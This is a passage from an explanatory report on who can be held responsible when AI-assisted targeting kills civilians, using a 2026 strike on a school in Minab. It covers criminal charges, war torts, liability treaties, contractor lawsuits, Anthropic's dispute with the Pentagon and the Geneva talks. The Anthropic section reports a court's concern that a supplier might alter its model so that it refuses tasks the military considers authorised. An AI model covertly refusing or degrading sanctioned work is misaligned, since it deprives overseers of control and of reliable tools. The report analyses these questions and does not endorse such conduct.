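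Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a similar idea in 2022. In their "moral gambit", the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility for its unpredicted effects, while hoping there will be none. Taddeo and Blanchard want this acceptance to be informed, so these people must understand the system and how predictable it is, and weigh its risks against its benefits and the need for it. They also call for ethical audits and a process for finding and correcting mistakes. But they consider the gambit permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so it could not justify a missile strike.

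Consenting to blame does not make a person blameworthy. A court that let a volunteer serve a murderer's sentence would be punishing an innocent person, and so would a court that punished a general for an error no reasonable test could have revealed, even if the general had accepted responsibility in writing. Consent can, however, justify milder consequences, such as a Navy captain's loss of command after a collision. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore a better basis for removing someone from a post than for sending them to prison. A general who signed despite poor test results is already at fault, and the signature mainly helps to prove it.

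Military incentives may also make the promise empty. After the 2021 Kabul strike, General McKenzie publicly took full responsibility and then recommended that nobody be punished. A person who signs in advance to accept responsibility could also go unpunished unless someone outside the chain of command could enforce the promise. Commanders usually decide whether to pursue a charge like dereliction, even when they may share the blame.

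A real penalty could make officers too cautious. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because people blame them for deaths from a medicine they approved but rarely for deaths among patients waiting for one. A general might refuse to sign for software that would have caught the outdated entry in the bakery case, and nobody would blame the general for the baker's death. To counter this, a military could require officers to sign and give reasons for refusing a system as well as for using it.

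### Who could be charged over Minab

Most published legal analyses of Minab date from March and April 2026, before reporters learned of the analyst's note and the bypassed warnings. The table shows how current law applies to the information reported since then.

| Person | War crime | Command responsibility | Dereliction of duty | Unreleased facts that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who noted the school in 2019 | No; the analyst recorded the truth | No; the analyst is not known to have commanded anyone involved | Only if correcting the official database was part of the job, and probably too late | The analyst's instructions |
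| Manager of the target database | Very unlikely | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Possible for someone in uniform with a duty to pass on corrections | Who received the 2019 note, and who had to connect the two systems |
| Commander who approved the strike | Only if recklessness counts and the commander ignored a serious risk | Only if a subordinate committed a crime, which probably also depends on recklessness | The most plausible charge | What the warnings said, who bypassed them and whether there was time to check |
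| Staff of the software supplier | Very unlikely | No, unless courts adopt Scharf and Bazzy's extension | No, because they are civilians | What the company had to check, what its tests showed and who chose the settings |

The case against the commander has become stronger since March. Orenstein thought command responsibility was unlikely to apply without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning about the school. Even if the warnings that CNN later reported were only general, the commander may have known that some of the targets were probably wrong, without knowing which ones. Whether taking that risk was reckless would depend partly on how long it would have taken to get recent images of the buildings on the list.

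The Pentagon's report should also answer Orenstein's question of whether anyone looked at the result of the first missile before the next ones hit. An officer who saw signs of a school and let the attack continue would be in a far worse position than anyone listed in the table. If planners had programmed all the missiles in advance, with no chance to reassess, the fault would lie in the plan.

The missile crews are probably safe from prosecution under a test like the one in Calley's trial, because their orders were not obviously unlawful. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike are more exposed to prosecution. Defense Secretary Hegseth had denounced "stupid rules of engagement", and a prosecutor could use those words if changes to the rules had led to the attack, though nobody has shown that they did. As a civilian, Hegseth would also benefit from the more lenient test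 of what a superior knew, and he could not be charged with dereliction under the military code.

The supplier's responsibility depends largely on how Maven was set up. Bo explains that such platforms let military planners choose which data to use and can flag old information. If CENTCOM staff chose the wrong settings, the failure was theirs. If the company's engineers knew that the flag for old information did not work and told nobody, they would bear serious moral blame, but it is hard to see which existing war crime they would have committed.

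Advance acceptance of responsibility would have had its clearest effect on the commander. If a named general had signed a statement before the war accepting responsibility for the accuracy of the target list, superiors who were willing to act could have removed the general from command within weeks, without proving recklessness or finding out who had ignored which warning.

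## Proposals to make states, companies and institutions answer

Suppose the analyst in the bakery case did order a new photograph, and it happened to show an army truck outside. Everyone in the approval chain acted reasonably, so nobody committed a crime. The state did what the law required to verify the target, so it owes no reparation either, and the baker's family has no claim against anyone. Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon's targeting process for Minab, thinks the law is right not to treat such accidents as crimes, but calls the lack of any remedy a loophole. Careless forces can also use it, by answering a charge of recklessness with the defense that accidents happen in war.

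### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money. In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts" to deal with serious violations by autonomous weapons, and in 2022 extended the idea to every kind of weapon. The attacking state, rather than the soldier or the programmer, would owe money for civilian deaths, injuries and destroyed property, even if the attack was lawful. Crootof left open where claims would be heard, and an international claims commission is one possibility. War-crimes trials would continue alongside these claims, just as a driver who kills someone can face both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

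Under this kind of strict liability, a family must prove that the attack caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. The families in Minab would not need to know who read the analyst's 2019 note or what Maven displayed. They would still have to prove whose missile hit the school, which President Trump has disputed. Proving this can take years, as the Hawija case showed.

Corn's warning about judging attacks by their results also applies here. An attacker would have to pay for harm to civilians whom the enemy had deliberately kept beside the target. A commission could divide the compensation between the two sides, but it would have to hear the arguments about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid.

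### A treaty modelled on falling satellites

Mauri (2024), a lawyer at the University of Florence, offers a narrower version in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, arguing that existing law already covers most wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons. A state is responsible if it meant to hit a protected target, or if it failed to prevent a malfunction that it should have foreseen. The gap in responsibility appears only with what Mauri calls a "false positive", when a state has tested its weapon carefully and the weapon still selects the wrong target.

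Judges could close part of this gap by requiring states to take more care. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible after a gunman killed ten people at a school. Finland's gun laws were adequate and the authorities had no sign of an immediate threat, but the court found that they had a special duty of diligence and should have confiscated the weapon. Mauri thinks courts could treat autonomous weapons the same way, but doubts this would be enough. It would stretch the law, and the United States, Israel, China and Russia have not accepted the jurisdiction of the courts and monitoring bodies that might take this approach.

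Mauri therefore prefers a new treaty based on the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects. Launching a satellite is lawful but dangerous, and people on the ground have no part in it. If a satellite falls on them, the launching state must pay even if it did nothing wrong. If it hits another satellite, the injured state has to prove fault, because both owners were engaged in the same dangerous activity. A farmer under an armed drone is in the same position as the people on the ground. By the same reasoning, enemy soldiers would have a weaker claim.

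Mauri's proposed treaty would make a state pay for every false positive, a principle Mauri calls "killer pays", after the rule in environmental law that the polluter pays. Ordinary responsibility would still apply to faults the state could have prevented. The treaty would also set demanding standards for testing. Mauri wants victims to be able to apply directly to a claims commission, whereas the space convention lets only states bring claims and gives them one year to do so.

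The space convention is not an encouraging precedent. In its best-known case, a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid half of what Canada had asked for and never expressly accepted liability. Mauri concedes that the first states to use autonomous weapons may refuse to sign a similar treaty. Such a treaty would also not help the families in Minab if, as the Pentagon says, people chose the targets, though Crootof's proposal would cover them.

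### Does paying make armies more careful?

The United States already pays some families, through voluntary payments called condolence or *ex gratia* payments, which are not an admission of fault. In Iraq and Afghanistan the usual limit was $2,500 for a death, according to a 2007 review by Congress's auditors, who counted more than $29 million in condolence payments between 2003 and 2006. After the Kunduz strike, the military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Congress made up to $3 million available for 2020, but the Pentagon reported that it had neither offered nor made any payments from that money.

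These sums are too small to affect how anyone plans a strike. At the Kunduz rate, payments for the 156 deaths in the Minab prosecutor's count would total $936,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile (roughly $2 million). The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, the total would be about $2 billion.

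The amount paid for each civilian death could determine whether checking a target is financially worthwhile. Suppose a new photograph costs $5,000 in staff and aircraft time, and one in 200 listed targets is a building where a strike would kill ten civilians. At $6,000 a death, a photograph saves an average of $300 in payments, so a command that cared only about money would skip it. At $13 million a death, the average saving is $650,000.

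This assumes that whoever skips the photograph also bears the cost, but the treasury would usually pay, not the general who saved the time. American police forces have a similar arrangement. In a sample of large jurisdictions, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that people won in civil-rights cases against the police. A government could charge payments to the budget of the command that ordered the strike, but the command might then have a stronger motive to deny that anyone had died. That is a serious risk when armed forces mostly count the deaths themselves.

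Payment might make careless attacks seem more acceptable. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for arriving late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Nobody knows whether commanders would react the same way. Mauri answers that a state could not simply skip its tests and pay, because it would then be at fault and ordinary responsibility would apply. But to prove that fault, someone outside the state would have to read its test records, which are likely to be secret.

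The case for compensation rests on recognition as well as deterrence. A payment that a family can claim as a right is an acknowledgement that someone wronged or at least harmed them, while an officer decides whether to offer a condolence payment. The Dutch approach in Hawija funds projects but not individual victims, so a family can benefit from a rebuilt road without ever receiving an answer to its own claim.

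### When victims can sue a supplier

US law gives military contractors a good deal of protection from lawsuits. The leading case began when a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea in 1983 and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

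Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the companies that built the *Vincennes*' Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the targets of an authorised military attack.

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor*. In 2016 an employee of the contractor Fluor set off a suicide bomb at a US base in Afghanistan, wounding Winston Hencely, a soldier. Hencely accused Fluor of failing to supervise the man as the military had instructed. A lower court had blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities. The justices voted six to three to let it continue. They held that federal law displaces a claim of this kind only if the contractor's conduct was in effect the military's own decision.

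The *Hencely* ruling could affect suppliers of targeting software. If the Pentagon told a supplier to display old intelligence without checking it, the supplier could argue that it had built what the customer ordered. But if the contract required a warning about old data and the warning did not work, the ruling would make that defence much harder. Palantir's claim that it was not responsible for the underlying data would then depend partly on the wording of its contract.

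Foreign victims would still face serious obstacles. Hencely was an American soldier and not the target of a US attack, so the 1992 reasoning may still apply to people hit by an authorised strike. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege. According to the law firm Freshfields, the three dissenting justices warned that such suits could force the government to hand over classified material and commanders to testify about wartime decisions.

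Suppliers may respond by charging more. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were preparing to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of a supplier's negligence, but a supplier with careful engineers could undercut one without them. Crootof wrote the day after the ruling that contractors are indemnified from product liability. This is still mostly true of products the military specified, but it is now too broad for work that departs from the military's instructions.

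### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier could also try to prevent harm by limiting how customers use its product. Anthropic allowed many national-security uses of Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute from a later court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

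The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out, and that a model with built-in restrictions could fail during an operation. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the government punished it for saying so. It also objects that it had no chance to respond before the designation.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that she also blocked President Trump's government-wide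 ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law is about suppliers that might secretly sabotage a product or extract data, and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

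The judges also disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over its model. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin had found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running inside the government's secure systems. But the company could still put new restrictions into the next version, so Lin's finding does not fully answer Katsas's concern.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had announced no decision by early December. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI workload had already moved off Anthropic's products (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

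Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented the Minab strike even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Maven is a decision-support system, and the ban on autonomous warfare does not obviously cover a target that a person approves. A supplier's limits are also easy to get around. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Crootof thinks nobody should rely on private companies for this kind of check, because they normally have every reason to exaggerate what their products can do. For the same reason, Crootof takes it seriously when a company warns that its own product is unsuitable. (A company may also gain from a reputation for caution, so the warning is not completely disinterested.)

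The Pentagon's position makes responsibility easier to assign in one respect, because if the armed forces alone decide how to use a model, they cannot easily blame the supplier for a bad use. Trump's June memorandum extends the government's control by requiring suppliers to get its approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. A company that discovered a dangerous fault would therefore need permission to fix it. If an official refused and the fault later killed someone, a record of the refusal would be strong evidence of who had accepted the risk.

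### The rise and fall of the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm was meant to prevent mistaken strikes, regardless of who might be to blame for them. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered it in January 2022, after the Kabul strike and a series of newspaper investigations into earlier strikes. That December, Congress wrote into law one of the plan's main parts, a centre for studying and spreading ways to protect civilians. A permanent policy for the whole department followed a year later. The new staff were supposed to help commands understand where civilians were, investigate reports of harm and make sure planners learned from them. The plan also required the department to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians, so its supporters did not see software only as a danger.

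The department began to dismantle the programme in 2025, after Hegseth took office wanting the armed forces to concentrate on lethality. Only one official remained on CENTCOM's casualty team.

Supporters of the cuts can argue that extra reviewers slow down commanders and put soldiers at risk. The study of special operations that Crootof cites is evidence against this, but better intelligence could have both protected civilians and made the missions more successful, so the study does not prove that more reviewers would help. The programme also had less than three years to work before the cuts, and most of its staff had been in their jobs for even less time.

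Its collapse does show a weakness in relying on internal offices. A secretary who considers them a nuisance can leave their posts empty, even where the law requires an office to exist. Crootof hopes that a duty to compensate victims would be harder for a careless leader to undermine, because claims for payment would keep coming whoever was in charge.

### Finding an owner for each decision

When the civilian-harm staff left, someone else should have taken over their work. Holland Michel offers a way to find such gaps before a strike. It relies on the idea of an "accountability surface", the extent to which people involved in using force can be held to account for undue harm. Holland Michel models the term on "attack surface", which in computer security means the extent to which hackers could get into a system. Unlike an attack surface, an accountability surface should be large, so a military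 would ask whether each new tool makes it larger or smaller.

Officials would begin by listing the ways in which the system could fail and the ways in which a person could fail while using it. They would then decide where the buck stops for each one. Applied to the bakery case, the list might include these entries:

| Possible failure | Who could own it | What the owner would have to produce afterwards |
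|---|---|---|
| An entry in the target database goes out of date | The manager of the database | The date and result of the last review |
| A correction never reaches the official database | The officer in charge of connecting the systems | A record of what happened to each correction |
| The software does not flag an old photograph | The official who accepted the software | The test results and the instructions to users |
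| Analysts approve targets too quickly to check them | The commander who set the pace | The time allowed for each target |
| Nobody looks for civilians because the post is vacant | The official who cut the post or left it empty | A written decision on who took over the work |

Because the list would name the person responsible for linking two databases, it would be much harder for an official to say that this was somebody else's job. The list would also give a prosecutor considering a charge of dereliction the clear duty that the charge requires.

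Holland Michel warns that adding people to a process does not necessarily make it more accountable, because each addition can make it harder to work out who was responsible. A military could also misuse the list by naming a junior officer for a problem that only a general has the money to fix. The people named therefore need the authority to correct the failures assigned to them. Because no list will be complete, Holland Michel also wants armed forces to plan for unexpected failures and to publish what they intend to do when an automated system contributes to harm. Even if the list is published and names someone for every failure on it, it does not oblige anyone to punish those people.

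### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries declared that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 countries in support.

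In early September 2026 the experts adopted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not reflect all the progress countries had made but was a sufficient basis for a treaty. By the middle of that week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement. The decision on a treaty fell to a review conference of the convention's 128 parties in November.

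The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), most countries at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night, supporters repeatedly weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. They changed "protocol" to "instrument", and by 3:30 a.m. they had also changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The United States has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

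The talks have produced some agreed language on responsibility. In 2019, the convention's members adopted principles stating that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A 2022 report by the expert group adds that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons. This confirms existing law, under which a lawful accident is not a wrongful act, so a binding treaty with the same wording would still leave the baker's family without a claim.

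The convention's talks also concentrate on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so they mostly don't cover software like Maven. The UN General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as was done for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join, and neither has joined those two treaties.

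### What each proposal would repair

| Proposal | Failure it would repair | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| War torts | Victims of a lawful accident have no claim | The treasury pays, so careless officers may lose nothing |
| Mauri's treaty | Nobody pays when a well-tested autonomous weapon picks the wrong target | Errors by people using decision-support systems |
| Lawsuits against suppliers | A supplier ignores the military's instructions | Faults in a design the military approved, and evidence the government keeps secret |
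| Limits set by a supplier | A customer uses a model for a task the supplier considers unsafe | Errors in permitted uses, and rivals that set no such limits |
| Civilian-harm staff | Nobody has the job of looking for civilians | A later secretary can cut the posts, and victims remain unpaid |
| A list of owners | Officials can each say that a check was someone else's job | Superiors may still decline to impose a penalty |
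| A binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Countries have no common rules for these weapons | States that refuse to join, and most targeting software |

Civilian-harm staff or a named owner for the database links might have prevented the Minab strike. War torts could have helped prevent it only if the prospect of paying had already made commanders more careful. But they are the only proposal here that would let the families claim compensation now, without waiting for the Pentagon to publish its report or for anyone to prove who was at fault.
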